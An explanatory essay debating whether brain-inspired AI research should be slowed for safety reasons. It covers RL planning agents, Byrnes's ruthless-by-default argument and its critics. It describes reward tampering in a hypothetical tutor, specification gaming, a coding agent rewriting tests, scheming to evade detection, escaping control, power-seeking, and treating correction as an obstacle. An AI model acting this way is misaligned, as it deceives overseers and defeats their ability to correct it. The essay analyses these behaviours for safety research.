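# Should neuroscience-inspired AI research be discouraged on safety grounds?

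## What brain-inspired AI is and how it differs from a language model

Brain-inspired artificial intelligence is research that builds machines using ideas about how nervous systems work. The practice is as old as AI. In the 1940s Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts modelled the neuron as a logic gate, Frank Rosenblatt later turned that model into a machine that could learn, and today's neural networks descend from both. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Zador, Fellous and colleagues, 2026) uses the name NeuroAI both for studying brains to find principles that might improve AI and for using AI to study brains. Some alignment researchers, who study how to get an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend, would like part of this work to slow down, while others regard the same part as one of the better routes to a safe machine.

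Suppose a foundation receives a proposal to work out how the cerebral cortex learns. A result might help people with epilepsy or dementia, but it might also give AI developers a better learning algorithm. The foundation has to decide whether success would make the world safer, and the proposal's scientific merit doesn't settle that. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who became an AI safety researcher, wishes that people everywhere would stop working out the details of the brain's learning algorithms until safety research is much further along. He writes this in *"Learning from scratch" in the brain* (revised 2026), part of his series *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety*.

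That wish comes from the idea of differential technology development, which means trying to make protective technologies arrive before dangerous ones. A funder who follows this idea considers less whether a technology will ever exist than which parts of it their money would speed up.

### What people mean by "brain-inspired"

Some researchers in the field build hardware. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 run networks of artificial neurons that communicate in brief pulses, called spikes. The circuits do work only when a spike arrives, which is meant to save energy. Zador and colleagues estimate that the human brain uses roughly 20 watts and that training one frontier language model takes around 50 gigawatt-hours, enough to run a brain for about 285,000 years. Cheaper chips affect who can afford AI without changing what an AI is trying to do.

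A second practice is borrowing loosely from the brain's architecture. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found that the visual cortex processes images in a hierarchy. Kunihiko Fukushima and then Yann LeCun used this finding to develop convolutional networks, which detect small local features and combine them layer by layer. What else counts as borrowing is a matter of judgment. Zador and colleagues trace the attention mechanism in transformers, the network design behind today's language models, to how the cortex allocates its resources. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist writing in the magazine *Asterisk*, thinks the brain had little influence on the transformer. The disagreement may not matter much, because a resemblance as general as "process what is relevant" is easy to find after the fact.

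Other researchers train a network on brain data, adjusting it until its internal activity matches recordings from people or animals. They hope it will learn something of how the brain represents the world. Still others aim for whole brain emulation, a program that reproduces a particular brain closely enough to behave as its owner would. That requires at least a connectome, a map of the connections between neurons. Researchers have one for the fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, but Zador and colleagues caution that a wiring map is not enough to produce behaviour. They estimate that a functional digital twin of the human brain is twenty years away.

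The safety dispute is mainly about algorithm-level copying, which means finding out what procedure the brain uses to learn and plan, and writing code that does the same. The proposal the foundation is considering is of this kind. *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) surveys this work at the level of single connections. Nearly all modern networks learn by backpropagation, which works out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. It sends the error backwards through an exact mirror image of the forward connections, and there is no good evidence that brains have such a mirror image. Researchers have therefore tried substitutes. In one, feedback alignment, the error travels back through fixed random connections, and the forward connections gradually adapt until the scrambled signal becomes useful. This works surprisingly well on various tasks, but the rule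 that real synapses follow is still unknown.

Brain-inspired AI research could lead to what Byrnes calls brain-like AGI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work. In *What’s the problem & Why work on it now?* (revised 2024), Byrnes defines AGI as brain-like if it uses the main algorithmic ingredients that make humans intelligent, whether its builders copied those ingredients or reinvented them. The definition doesn't require spiking neurons, special chips or consciousness, and it excludes whole brain emulation. Builders could also leave out whole parts of the brain, such as the cerebellum, since some people born without one live independently and hold down jobs. Byrnes compares this selective copying to the work of the Wright brothers, who studied soaring birds closely but didn't build a plane that flapped its wings.

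A particular kind of algorithm gives this broad category its content, although a critic might complain that the category is too broad for forecasting. Byrnes sees large overlap between the safety of brain-like AGI and the safety of actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning, and hardly any with the safety of language models.

### What a planning agent computes

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system learns to act so as to collect more of a numerical reward. The rule that computes the reward is the reward function. An RL agent tries to maximise not the next reward but the discounted return:

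G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here rₖ is the reward that arrives k steps from now, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

In model-based RL, the agent also learns a model of the world, which predicts what will follow from an action in a given situation, and uses it to plan. In an actor-critic design, one part of the agent chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates V(s), the amount of reward that will follow from a situation s.

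Put such an agent in a kitchen early in the morning, with coffee made and no milk. Its reward function pays 10 for a white coffee and 4 for a black one. A step lasts five minutes and γ is 0.9. The agent generates candidate plans and uses its world model to predict where each would lead. Drinking the coffee black now is worth 4. A trip to the shop takes four steps and ends in a white coffee, so it is worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6. The remaining plan is to knock on the neighbour's door, which takes one step, and the world model gives a 60% chance that the neighbour is in and has milk. If the knock fails, the agent need not simulate the rest of the morning, because the critic already has an estimate for the situation "at home, no milk, shop open": 6.6. The neighbour plan is therefore worth 0.9 × (0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 6.6), or about 7.8, and it wins. Written generally, for plans that look n steps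 ahead:

best plan = argmax over plans of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿV(sₙ)]

"Argmax" means the plan that makes the quantity after it largest, and E is the average over all the possibilities in the world model.

The agent then acts. It knocks, nobody answers, and the reward for that step is zero. Now it learns. The world model lowers its 60%. The critic had valued the situation before the knock at 7.8, and what the agent actually has is a situation worth 6.6 one step later, or 5.9 after discounting. The critic moves its old estimate part of the way towards the new figure:

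V(s) ← V(s) + α[r₀ + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves, and s′ is the situation after the step. The quantity in square brackets, here about −1.9, is the reward prediction error. It is the best-known link between this mathematics and the brain, because the firing of some dopamine neurons closely parallels it. Zador and colleagues note, however, that later work found those signals more varied than a single number. The actor also adjusts, becoming less likely to try the neighbour first on similar mornings. Then the agent plans again from where it stands and walks to the shop.

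Nobody showed this agent how to get milk. It could settle on a plan that no person has ever tried, provided its world model is good enough to evaluate it. When it compares plans, it doesn't count the neighbour's feelings about a knock at six in the morning unless they affect its later rewards or the programmer added a term for them. The argument that such agents would be ruthless starts from this omission.

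### What a language model computes

A language model starts from a different calculation. In pretraining, developers show a network an enormous quantity of human text and have it predict each token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. Training reduces this loss:

L = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. For example, after "The coffee's made but there's no milk, so I'll", the network might give "ask" a probability of 30%, "drink" 25% and "go" 20%. If the writer's next word was "ask", the loss on that token is −ln 0.3, or about 1.2. Training slightly adjusts the network's parameters to make "ask" more likely in similar contexts. If its probability rose to 60%, the loss would fall to about 0.5.

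A language model is pretrained to predict the text a person wrote. If the writer describes asking a neighbour for milk for coffee, the loss is the same whether or not the writer ever got the milk. This is imitative learning, in which a system learns to produce what a human would produce in the same situation, including bad ideas. To predict the sentence well, the network may need to learn a lot about kitchens and neighbours, perhaps even something that deserves to be called a world model. But during pretraining it uses that knowledge to predict text, not to get milk.

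Post-training follows. Developers usually have the model imitate examples of good answers first and then apply reinforcement learning: the model writes complete answers, something scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers likelier. In reinforcement learning from human feedback the score comes from a second network, which developers have fitted to people's judgements about which of two answers is better. On mathematics or programming tasks the score can come from an automatic check. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying far from the model they started with, so the full objective looks like this:

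maximise E[R(answer)] − β × (distance from the starting model)

R is the score and β sets the weight of the penalty. If asked about the milk, this model might draft one reply that suggests the neighbour and another that does the same but mentions the hour. If raters prefer the second, more considerate reply, that kind of reply becomes more common.

So language models are partly RL systems too. Both they and brain-like agents use reward, but they differ in how large a part reward plays and in what is rewarded. In the milk example, the model was rewarded for text that people liked. If a developer connected the same model to a shopping service and scored it on whether milk arrived, the reward would depend on the outcome, and the model would have moved some way towards the planning agent. The two sides disagree about how far post-training has already moved language models in that direction.

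Brain-inspired AI and language models also differ in when they learn. The kitchen agent updated itself on the doorstep. Zador and colleagues point out that most deployed AI systems stop learning from experience when training ends. A language model can consult documents or reread a long conversation, but its parameters don't change. Brains keep learning, and Byrnes assumes that brain-like AGI would too.

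### The learner and the source of its rewards

In an ordinary RL program, the reward function is a separate piece of code, and Byrnes describes the same division in the brain. *Two subsystems: Learning & Steering* (revised 2026) divides the brain by whether a part "learns from scratch", meaning that its outputs are useless to the animal at first and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. The parts that do make up the Learning Subsystem, which holds the world model and makes the plans. It accounts for more than 90% of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum. On this view, the genome supplies the subsystem's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each region learns, but not the content.

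The rest of the brain, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is the Steering Subsystem. Byrnes compares it to the part of a company's software that encodes rules for particular cases. Its rules include raising goosebumps when the animal is cold and making food rewarding when the animal is short of food. It also has its own senses. In mice, for example, a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead connects directly to one that makes the animal run. The Steering Subsystem also sends rewards to the Learning Subsystem. Byrnes uses these rewards to explain why a squirrel's cortex learns to do squirrel things and a human's learns to do human things, although both run broadly similar learning algorithms.

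An AI programmer can therefore choose among many reward functions for the same learning algorithm. For example, an algorithm that learns chess can also learn Go if the programmer changes the rules and the definition of a win. Byrnes sorts the drives that a brain-like AGI could be given into three groups. The first contains drives that may be necessary for intelligence to develop at all, such as curiosity or an attraction to human speech. The second contains the other human drives, including the social instincts that make people care about one another's feelings. The third contains anything else a programmer might invent, and Byrnes's example is a drive to increase the balance of a bank account. No animal has a drive like this, but a programmer could write it in an afternoon, and Byrnes expects it would work well until the system became capable enough to borrow the money or hack the bank.

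However, programmers can fill the slot only with things they know how to compute, which makes bad drives easier to install than good ones. A program can look up a bank balance. Kindness is harder to specify because, in a system that learns from scratch, the concept, if it exists yet, is somewhere inside a huge unlabelled world model where programmers can't easily point to it. Byrnes lists "do what my supervisor wants" among the possible drives but adds that no one knows how to implement it.

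### How solid the division is

Byrnes says he is not sure whether his hypothesis is mainstream, because few neuroscientists have posed the question in his terms. He expects support from the modellers Randall O'Reilly, Jeff Hawkins and Dileep George, and opposition from evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker, who hold that the cortex contains innate specialised modules. Marblestone, who is sympathetic, describes the theory as "far from validated in its details".

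One of Byrnes's better arguments is based on the cerebellum, which has about 50 billion granule cells, tiny neurons that mix incoming signals in many combinations. A genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify every connection. If the fine wiring is random, nothing downstream can use the mixed signals without first learning what they mean.

Counts of cell types provide further support. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (Chen and Macosko, 2026) draws on recent atlases that sort the cells of the whole mouse brain by gene activity. The cortex and cerebellum have most of the neurons, but deep structures such as the hypothalamus and brainstem have the greatest variety of neuron types. To explain this, Chen and Macosko propose that learning regions grow by repeating a few standard units, while steering regions grow by adding new specialised cells, with one kind of circuit for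 each innate task. They call the steering part the organism's reward function. The atlases are independent evidence, but the interpretation is less independent because the two neuroscientists took the subsystem idea from Byrnes and thank him for help with the writing. Also, a region built from repeated units could still start life with useful connections between them.

That possibility is the main neuroscientific objection, which Anthony Zador has pressed since 2019. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) states flatly that no natural organism starts from a randomly initialised network. Zador and colleagues point to edge detectors in the visual cortex and orderly maps of pitch in the auditory cortex, which exist before any task-specific learning. On this view, evolution has already done much of the cortex's training.

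Byrnes replies that the objection treats the brain as a single system. He thinks the brainstem could be responsible for all the useful behavior of newborn animals. Learning can also begin early. A three-month-old has already had about 4 million waking seconds of experience, and the cortex may start learning in the womb.

Recent studies of infants fit both accounts well, so they don't settle which is right. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex*, report such categories at two months of age. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* (2026) reports that all three regions that respond selectively to scenes in adults already do so within the first nine months, and it finds signs of this in babies under five months and in babies who cannot yet crawl. This timing counts against the view that the cortex needs years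 of practice. But the same study allows for a few weeks of passive looking, which would give a fast learner a lot of data.

Even structure that exists at birth need not be innate in the sense the objection requires. Before an animal's eyes open, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina. In 2008, Mark Albert and colleagues found that a simple learning algorithm trained on simulated waves developed detectors for oriented edges much like those in the primary visual cortex. *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds* (2026) extends the approach from that region to the large-scale organisation of the visual system. If brains learn this way too, the cortex learns its edge detectors from training data set up by the genome, which both camps could cite in their favour.

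This debate matters less to the foundation than its intensity suggests. An engineer who builds a model-based RL agent has to write a reward function whatever is true of the newborn cortex, so the claim about the reward slot survives the objection. The objection does affect what else someone might copy along with the cortex's learning ability. If evolution stored human leanings in the cortex, a faithful copy might inherit some of them. The examples so far are edges, pitches and visual categories, which are very different from concern for other people. Chen and Macosko place compassion and social bonding in the steering part of the brain, along with hunger and thirst. If they are right, a grant for research on the cortex's learning rules would pay for work on the learner but not on compassion or social bonding.

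## The case that brain-like agents would be ruthless by default

Byrnes expects that such a learner, with an ambitious goal and neither compassion nor a substitute for it, would treat people as tools or obstacles. A better learning algorithm would make it more capable but no kinder, so he wants research on such algorithms to wait.

Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, makes the argument in a dialogue with an imaginary optimist. ASI (artificial superintelligence) is AI far beyond human ability. By "ruthless sociopath" he means a system that lies, cheats and steals whenever this serves its goals, and that doesn't care whether anyone lives or dies, including its own programmers. Someone who is cruel to enemies and kind to friends doesn't qualify. "By default" means without techniques that nobody has invented yet.

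Byrnes, who has made a career of brain-like AGI safety, regards brain-like AGI as a threat to prepare for and thinks it will probably kill everyone. People often assume from his work that he is keen on brain-like AGI, but in the June 2026 revision of his introductory series he compares himself to people who work on earthquake safety, who expect earthquakes but don't admire them.

His argument has four premises:

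1. An AI that can build up a company over years, or found a new science, does things that random actions would almost never achieve. Something must explain how it finds the right actions.
2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that will bring about outcomes it wants, or it imitates people who already know what to do.
3. A search for the best way to reach an outcome, by any available means, is ruthless unless something in the design prevents it.
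4. Brain-like AGI would get its abilities from search and not from imitation.

If all four are true, brain-like AGI will be ruthless unless its designers prevent it, which Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do.

A consequentialist agent picks actions by their expected effect on its goals. The kitchen agent that went looking for milk is a simple example. Byrnes agrees with his optimist that it would be odd to expect ruthlessness from a mind picked at random. But engineers keep the minds that get difficult things done, and he thinks there are few ways to do that.

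The claim about imitation has to account for the fact that people imitate each other. Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people do this when they want to. Someone may take up skateboarding because a person they admire does it, or avoid it because a person they despise does it. A pretrained language model imitates people without any such motive. Byrnes also gives the example of watching a man wait in a queue and come away with ice cream. An observer with no social drives would learn what the man wants and how to get ice cream, but would feel no pull to join the queue unless they liked ice cream themselves. Similarly, a brain-like AGI could understand people's feelings in great detail and have no reason to care about them. Social instincts give most humans a reason to care, and a builder would have to give the AGI something similar.

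Byrnes also thinks language models would have to rely on search to reach ASI and would then become ruthless too, but the case about brain-like AGI doesn't depend on this claim.

### Three plans and a widening search

Suppose a company sells an AI tutor for Spanish. At the end of each week, the pupil gives a satisfaction score from 0 to 10, and that score is the tutor's reward. The tutor can correct mistakes and set dull but useful exercises, praise everything the pupil says, or get into the company's database and change the score. The numbers below are invented.

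| Plan | Predicted reward | Share of human tutors who would do it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest help | 7.0 | 90% |
| Flattery | 8.2 | 9.9% |
| Tampering with the report | 9.7 | 0.1% |

Tampering pays 10 if it works and nothing if an auditor notices, which happens 3% of the time.

An imitator picks each plan about as often as human tutors do. It is honest nine times in ten, tampers once in a thousand weeks and earns about 7.1 on average. A planner that compares all three plans tampers every time.

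No real planner can consider every plan, so suppose this one samples N plans at the human frequencies and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. It helps honestly only if all N plans are honest, which has probability 0.9ᴺ. It tampers if at least one plan involves tampering, which has probability 1 − 0.999ᴺ, and it flatters in the remaining cases.

| Plans considered (N) | Honest help | Flattery | Tampering |
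|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.9% | 64.1% | 1.0% |
| 100 | under 0.01% | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | about 0% | 36.8% | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | about 0% | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

When N is 1, the planner is just the imitator. From there to the bottom row, only the amount of search changes, while the reward and the pool of ideas the tutor draws from stay the same. A developer who tested the tutor at N = 10 would conclude that it had a flattery problem and might never see it tamper.

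The example assumes that tampering has a higher predicted reward than honest help. If honest help scored highest, more search would make the tutor more reliably honest. So the premise that search is ruthless depends on the claim that, for any reward function people currently know how to write, the highest-scoring option is something bad. Byrnes thinks this is true even of harmless-sounding aims. An agent given the aim "It's good if the human is happy" would search for whatever makes the human's happiness most certain, and the options might include drugging the human by force.

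### What agents have done with flawed rewards

When an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers didn't intend, researchers call it specification gaming. Byrnes says anyone who built RL agents or planners before language models became dominant will have seen it often.

In 2013 the programmer Tom Murphy wrote software that played Nintendo games. It analyzed a recording of human play, identified which numbers in the console's memory tended to rise, and searched for button presses that would raise them. Its world model was perfect because it could try out moves in a copy of the game. It played Tetris badly, and just before it would have lost, it paused the game and left it paused.

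The best-known case is from 2016, when OpenAI researchers trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where the targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, yet on average it scored about 20% more than human players. By 2020, DeepMind researchers had collected about 60 examples of specification gaming.

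These cases are good evidence that a written reward can differ from what its designer intended, and that optimisation exploits the difference. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, because people collect the amusing failures and don't count the agents that behaved as intended. The boat learned by trial and error over many games, without planning, so it shows what reward can reinforce but not what an agent that plans ahead would choose. Murphy's program is closer to such an agent, but it searched only a few seconds of button presses.

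Even careful designers may leave such gaps. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with their beliefs about how to get it. The tutoring company wants its pupils to learn Spanish, and it rewards satisfaction because it believes that satisfied pupils learn more. That belief stops being true once a tutor is optimising the satisfaction score.

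### Why punishment might teach concealment

*"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) argues that punishing tampering, the obvious fix, would fail because a "behaviorist" reward function penalizes only the cheating that someone notices. Byrnes calls a reward function behaviorist if it depends only on things outside the agent's head, meaning its visible actions and the state of the world. Game scores are behaviorist in this sense, and so is the reward in reinforcement learning from human feedback, because the scoring network is given only the finished answer.

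Suppose the company now sets the tutor's reward to −20 whenever an auditor finds tampering. If p is the chance of detection, the expected reward for tampering is 10(1 − p) − 20p, or 10 − 30p. Clumsy tampering that auditors catch half the time is worth −5, and training soon eliminates it. Careful tampering that they catch 3% of the time is worth 9.1, which is still more than the reward for flattery, so the penalty trains the tutor to tamper carefully.

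This arithmetic doesn't prove Byrnes right, though. If the company made the penalty −290 and kept the detection rate the same, the careful version would be worth only 1, and the tutor would give it up. Tax authorities similarly deter most people by auditing a few and punishing those they catch.

However, this kind of deterrence works only if the agent can't tell one occasion from another, and Byrnes has in mind an agent that can. Developers could plant honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave, and punish the agent for taking them. He compares the result to a prisoner whom guards catch and punish after several escape attempts. If a riot later leaves the guards dead and the gate open, the prisoner walks out, because he has learned which escapes fail and still wants to leave. A tutor that had learned to recognise unguarded moments, where p was one in a thousand, would again value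 tampering at 9.7 in those moments, even with the −290 penalty.

Byrnes's claim is about what the AI would do if it were sure of getting away with it. He calls a system "scheming" if it acts cooperative while looking for a chance to escape control or do something equally drastic, even if the chance never comes. He recommends honeypots as a check but not as the main way of making an AI safe.

Byrnes argues that even an AI that tutors Spanish or writes scientific papers would want to escape, because nearly any goal is easier to reach with a well-funded accomplice. A copy of the paper-writing AI, loose on the internet, could run extra experiments, buy computing power and hire ghostwriters. The same reasoning applies to an AI that wants to win video games.

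Byrnes considers several other fixes. Developers could train a network on many labelled examples of good and bad conduct and use it as the reward, but an agent that can fool people can also fool a network trained on their judgements. They could hope that the agent would learn the simpler rule "don't cheat" rather than "don't cheat unless nobody will know", but Byrnes points out that existing RL agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue. They could also reward only short-term results. He grants that this would reduce the danger, but the agent wouldn't be able to make good long-term plans.

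Byrnes has conceded a point about supervision by other AIs. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, has suggested that the reward function should become smarter as the agent does. A reader of Byrnes's essay described a version in which people start with an overseer that doesn't scheme and use each trustworthy AI to help train the next. Byrnes replied that this was a valid objection to what he had written and revised the passage, though he still doubts the plan for other reasons.

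Byrnes calls his positive case "not airtight". RL algorithms don't reliably find the best strategy, so an agent may never discover in training a strategy that would earn it more reward. He is also dissatisfied that the essay doesn't work out how the argument fails for rewards that depend on what an agent is thinking. He believes human social instincts are rewards of this type, and they are why he thinks a solution probably exists.

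### LeCun's planning agent

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design for a brain-inspired planning agent. It includes a world model, an actor that proposes actions and a module that computes cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* describes two parts of the cost module. The intrinsic cost measures the agent's immediate discomfort by rules that training cannot alter, and a trainable critic predicts future discomfort. The agent tries to keep its intrinsic cost low over the long run. Intrinsic cost therefore plays the same role as reward, except that the agent minimizes it, and the agent's safety depends heavily on what goes into it.

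LeCun suggests hunger (for a robot, a low battery), pain and curiosity as drives, along with some social ones, such as pleasure in human company and in the joy of people nearby. Byrnes (2023), in *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, thinks the selfish drives would work but the social ones wouldn't.

A robot that dislikes a low battery, and predicts that people might not recharge it, has a reason to secure its own power supply. More generally, agents with very different goals will tend to seek control over their situation because it helps with almost any goal, a tendency called instrumental convergence. Engineers could leave out hunger and pain, but an agent may need curiosity to learn at all. The robot would seek control only to keep its battery charged, so the argument applies even if LeCun is right that intelligence doesn't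 bring a desire to dominate, as he has long argued.

LeCun describes the social drives in only a few phrases, so Byrnes has to guess how someone would program them. In his version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and rate it from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether anyone nearby is joyful, praising the robot or in pain. A network learns to predict the ratings, and engineers then fix its parameters and install it in the intrinsic cost. The planner looks for situations that the network scores highly. People strapped to beds on heroin drips, thanking the robot for the heroin, might score very high. So might a video with an odd texture that happens to push the network's output far above anything it produced in training.

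Neural networks often behave strangely on inputs unlike their training data, and here a planner would search for those inputs. The critic has the same weakness. Its estimates are reliable for familiar situations, but an inventive agent proposes unfamiliar ones and will prefer those the critic overrates.

Byrnes allows that LeCun may have had something better in mind. In the discussion under the critique of LeCun, readers considered a cost that uses the world model's concepts instead of raw video, and one argued that a modified design might be alignable. Byrnes was puzzled about how the parts would fit together. The world model keeps learning, so its internal code for "a person in pain" may change, but the intrinsic cost is supposed to stay fixed and still read that code. This looks like an engineering problem rather than an impossibility, but LeCun's paper doesn't solve it.

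### Silver and Sutton's "era of experience"

David Silver, who led AlphaGo at DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, predict in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI will surpass people mainly by acting in the world over long periods and learning from the results. They think ratings by human experts limit what an AI can learn, because an expert who judges a plan in advance can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. They want rewards based on measured consequences. The reward could combine heart rate, sleep and steps for a user who wants to get fit, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish.

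In "Welcome to the Era of Experience", David Silver and Richard Sutton recognise that an agent pursuing one fixed measurement wouldn't be much use as a general assistant. They therefore sketch a two-level reward, in which a network selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal, and the user's reported satisfaction adjusts the network over time. They suggest this could identify and correct misalignment.

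Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees with them about where powerful AI is heading and looks for loopholes in the proposed rewards. An agent rewarded according to a step counter could attach the counter to a paint shaker, or force the user to exercise by threatening to kill them. An agent given five years to raise an exam mark could steal money to hire tutors or bribe the examiner. If satisfaction counts towards the reward, the agent could force people to report that they are satisfied. Byrnes also doesn't see how the two levels help, if they allow a flexible choice among rewards but every one of those rewards is dangerous.

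The weak point in this argument is the claim that every such reward is dangerous. Byrnes finds a loophole in each reward he considers, and he offers to do the same for any other that someone writes down. This is a good reason to distrust a particular proposal, but it doesn't prove that all of them are dangerous, or that an agent would find the loophole before its users noticed a smaller problem and corrected it.

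Silver relies on correction of that sort. In an interview on DeepMind's podcast, he said that a system attentive to human distress would change course once its paperclip-making began to upset people, though he didn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes accepts that such correction works today. Developers train an agent, watch what it does, switch it off and adjust the reward. He expects this routine to keep producing impressive and profitable agents until one plans well enough to anticipate the adjustment. That agent would treat the programmers' readiness to edit it as another obstacle to plan around.

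Silver and Sutton want agents to discover strategies beyond human understanding, but Silver's former colleagues at DeepMind want to prevent this. Their method, MONA, has an agent optimise only over the short term and relies on human approval for anything longer. In one of their test cases, a coding agent could score well by rewriting the tests so that they always passed. Byrnes thinks both groups are describing the same ability, and that real AGI will probably need it.

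### Objections

One objection is that the argument assumes ruthlessness without deriving it. Several readers of Byrnes's February essay pointed out that humans plan and pursue goals, yet most aren't ruthless. Byrnes answers that evolution built social instincts into the human reward function, so something in the human design did prevent ruthlessness. This is consistent, but it shows that the third premise has little content by itself, since a perfect maximiser of a score ignores whatever the score leaves out, almost by definition. The open question is whether trained agents would be anything like perfect maximisers of their scores.

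The alignment researcher Alex Turner doubts that they would. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he regrets spending thousands of hours on theorems about power-seeking, which he did because he had accepted that RL produces agents that maximise reward. He now thinks reward strengthens the thoughts and habits that led to it, but doesn't necessarily make the agent want the reward itself. A tutor rewarded thousands of times for explaining verbs may just learn to explain verbs, and might have no interest in editing the database.

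Byrnes accepts much of Turner's argument. In Byrnes's model, the planner evaluates plans with a learned critic rather than the reward function, and the two can differ. For example, people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicts are turning down something their innate reward system would score highly. But he concludes, more pessimistically, that a programmer who can't predict which values the critic will learn can't count on their being good. Turner's argument weakens the specific prediction that the agent will tamper with its reward, but leaves the vaguer one that it will want something its designers didn't choose.

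*Physics of RL* (2026), a theoretical paper, suggests that each of them could be right under different conditions. It uses a simple mathematical model to study when training favours agents that reason about how to get reward over agents that merely behave in rewarded ways. In the model, more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, and enough variety makes it prevail even if it is very rare at the start. When training variety and initial rarity are plotted on logarithmic scales, the boundary between the two outcomes is roughly a straight line. An agent that only teaches Spanish can earn reward through a habit of explaining verbs, but one that has to earn reward in a thousand unrelated jobs gets more use out of a general habit of working out what earns reward. Brain-like AGI would be in the second position, which favours Byrnes, although a toy model can't show where the boundary lies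 for real systems.

An agent could also fall between Byrnes's ruthless planner and a harmless one. It could care about both outcomes and its own conduct, and refuse to falsify reports whatever the benefit. Participants in the discussion under *Foom & Doom 2* disagree about whether such an agent would drop its scruples as it reflected on them. Byrnes is less pessimistic on this question than Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. If the Spanish tutor had such a scruple, it would rule out every plan it considered tampering before comparing the rest, and a wider search would then do much less harm. It would still do some, because the tutor's concept of tampering has boundaries, and a search through 10,000 plans will find harmful ones just outside them.

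Another proposal, from one of Byrnes's commenters, is to train a brain-like system, discard the part that chooses actions, and use the learned world model with conventional planning software. Engineers could also run a suspect agent inside the world model and see whether its plans kill anyone. Byrnes asks how they would know if the world model were 10 million unlabelled concepts with a billion connections between them, and a plan were just a list of a few thousand of those concepts. If the system consults and edits its model five times a second, as he supposes a human does, people can't inspect each step, and a rival company that skips the inspection will get ahead.

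Interpretability research might reduce the technical difficulty of reading the model. The rival company is a reason to expect that someone will build the dangerous version, but that doesn't mean the restrained version is useless. For self-driving cars, the commenter's example, a good predictive model would be valuable without any open-ended agent attached to it.

Real agents also search through few plans, make mistakes, and have other agents watching them. A second commenter argued that someone who only pretended to care about their friends would do badly in the long run, because people are good at telling what others are thinking and it is hard work to keep a false story going alongside the true one. Real kindness evolved under that kind of scrutiny, so AI systems that other capable AIs were constantly checking might develop it too. Byrnes thinks lying tires most people emotionally rather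 than intellectually, and notes that people switch easily between talking about a television character and the actor.

His better reply is that natural selection acted on the human reward function itself, over many generations, and could by chance produce one that made people kind. Ordinary RL training doesn't change the reward function, so scrutiny shapes only what the agent learns to do under it. Under the commenter's scheme, developers would also have to select among reward functions, which they could try but don't normally do.

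Limits on search mainly affect when an agent would become ruthless. An agent that considers a hundred plans belongs in the middle of the table, where the most common failure is flattery, which users can see. Byrnes doesn't think this stage would last. He argues that anyone who can build one AI with the abilities of a brilliant scientist can soon run a million copies that share what they learn, and that together the copies would search far more widely than any person.

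Finally, search and imitation may not be the only explanations for impressive feats. Byrnes argues that conventional programming can also do impressive things but won't lead to ASI, and that if another route existed, many people would be working on it and he would have heard. That is a reasonable guess about the field, but it doesn't justify near-certainty. The two explanations can also overlap. In the table, the tutor imitates when it comes up with plans and searches when it picks one. This overlap matters more for language models, which combine the two, than for brain-like AGI, which Byrnes defines as getting its competence from reward and planning.

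Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, may soon test part of this. In *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, its investor Sequoia Capital describes the company's approach as reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data. When a commenter asked Byrnes what would change his mind, he said he would "DEFINITELY feel confused" if a company dropped pretraining entirely, trained by RL from a random start and got a system that wasn't psychopathic. Such a result would be hard to recognise because, on his account, an agent competent enough to scheme would behave well while people were watching. Good behaviour alone therefore couldn't count against his view, and researchers would need some way to read the agent's plans.

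## The case that brain-like designs make human-like values easier to reach

Humans learn from reward and plan decades ahead, yet most of them care what happens to other people. Byrnes credits their social instincts, but other researchers draw a more hopeful conclusion. They argue that if the only known general intelligence came to care about others, engineers who want a caring machine should copy more of the human brain's design.

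Some of these optimists would like an AGI that learns as a brain does. Others only want to use neuroscience to improve existing language models and vision systems, and much of the evidence supports only this smaller aim.

### People as evidence

*Shard Theory*, a series of online essays by Pope, Turner and colleagues (2022), treats human lives as evidence about alignment. Each childhood is, in effect, a training run in which a learning algorithm, some innate rewards and years of experience produce a person with values. Billions of these runs have finished, and anyone can observe the results, whereas nobody has completed one for brain-like AGI.

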